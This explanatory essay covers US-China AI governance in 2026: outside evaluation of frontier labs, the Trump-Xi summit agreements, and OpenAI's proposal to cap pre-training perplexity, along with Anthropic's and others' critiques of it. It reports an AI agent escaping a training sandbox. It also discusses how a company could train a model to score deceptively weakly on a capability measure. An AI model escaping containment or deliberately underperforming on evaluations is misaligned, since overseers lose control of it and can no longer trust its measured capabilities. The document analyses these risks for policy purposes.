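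Inspectors might learn more by going inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk teams have.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early trial of such access. Outside evaluators examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. The redactions mainly affected the public, since the evaluators had already seen the evidence. Under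 a treaty, though, China would have to either trust evaluators whose evidence it could not see or send its own people into an American lab.

### How each side reads the other's companies

For such a treaty to work, each government would also have to believe that the other was not secretly running the companies it claimed to regulate. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit the use of an important technology. They can also point to the agency's former director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compare AI with nuclear weapons. American analysts often assume that the Chinese state already controls the country's labs, even those it does not formally own.

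Both views have some evidence, but both leave a lot out. Anthropic sued the US government and won most of its claims in one court. Chinese companies have lobbied their regulator and got softer rules. But a government planning for the worst case may pay more attention to the engineers at the security agency than to the lawsuit.

Observers disagree about what Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's H200 chip means. Graylin and Rosenwasser take it as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI, because a country in a hurry would buy the best chips it could get. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees it as an attempt to build a domestic chip industry. A government preparing for a long contest might accept worse chips now to avoid depending on its rival later, so the resistance is good evidence only against a short race.

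These misreadings could push both countries toward seizing their labs. Suppose Washington put security officials inside an American lab to protect its model weights. Beijing might conclude that the lab had become a weapons program and order a Chinese company to stop publishing models and work with a state institute. American officials could then cite that order as proof that China had a state AI project and that the United States needed one too.

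According to The Cairo Review essay, events that might bring the United States closer to taking over its AI companies include a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that China had connected frontier models to its military systems. An American breakthrough might have the same effect on Beijing. Success by one country's companies could therefore give the other country's government a reason to seize its own companies.

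So far there is evidence only of a milder version of this process. Washington's new say over American models may have helped prompt Beijing's talks about limiting overseas access to Chinese ones.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. The Cairo Review essay supports talks that include China but recommends limiting them to narrow topics, such as reporting accidents, protecting model weights and giving notice before releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. These would be easier to agree on than a ceiling on capability, because neither the United States nor China would have to give up a lead.

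### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the fall of 2026. Xi spent three days in Washington in late September, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

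| Summit | What the two sides reportedly agreed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| September | A channel for AI-related incidents | Announcements by both governments |
| September | Faster work on military crisis communications | Announcements by both governments |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | Press reports, without details |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

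CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. The summit's AI incident channel resembles a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents that might start a war. Both governments held the weapons themselves and would normally have learned of an accident from their own officers.

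With AI, a company will often learn of an incident before any government does. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The channel would be useful in such a case only if the company told Washington quickly and Washington chose to tell Beijing. California has required AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but they report to state officials. A federal reporting requirement would make the channel much more useful.

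The November understanding on military decisions is closer to traditional arms control, because it concerns what the two armed forces do. Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approved a list of targets in two seconds would count as involved, and a foreign government would have great difficulty finding out whether the officer had read the list.

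The leaders also left the central term vague. After the September summit, the White House said they had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. In Shenzhen they discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Leaders can hold talks without a definition, but an inspector would need to know which systems the term covered.

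Bessent said the military understanding would last despite the two countries' competition. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The new chip restrictions had come three days before Trump and Xi met. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The companies propose their own limits

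On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building AI while preserving people's control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

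The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it always gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. Better models have lower scores, so a company would promise not to go below a certain score until it met the safety condition.

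OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before, admitting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Governments used to guard such information closely. The Soviet Union did not give the United States official figures for its long-range weapons until the two countries were negotiating a treaty they signed in 1979.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is measured after pre-training, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against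 a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two models had roughly the same loss.

A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit held, then advance quickly when it loosened.

Companies could cheat, too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would make it look weaker than it was. A plutonium inspector can bring an instrument, but a perplexity score depends on a model that the company could have trained to do badly. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be better than nothing, and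 that perplexity limits could form part of a stronger system.

Enforcement is even less developed than measurement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. A limit that loosens only after a company passes a hard safety test could delay a dangerous model, so the education writer Stephen Downes is too dismissive when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). But nobody has written the safety test, and a company that wanted to go ahead would have reason to prefer an easy one.

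A private agreement might also conflict with American antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Kaplan describes limits that each company could adopt individually, which might reduce that risk but would also make it easier to drop out. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Altman seems to accept that governments have to be involved, since he urged the UN Security Council in September to have countries adopt shared standards.

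The companies can still start finding out which measurements are hard to fake before governments agree on anything. They are better placed to do this than diplomats because they have the models and most of the people who understand them. American chemical companies did something similar when they opened plants for trial inspections during negotiations over the chemical weapons treaty. But those governments had already decided to ban the weapons, and Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed that AI capability should have a limit.
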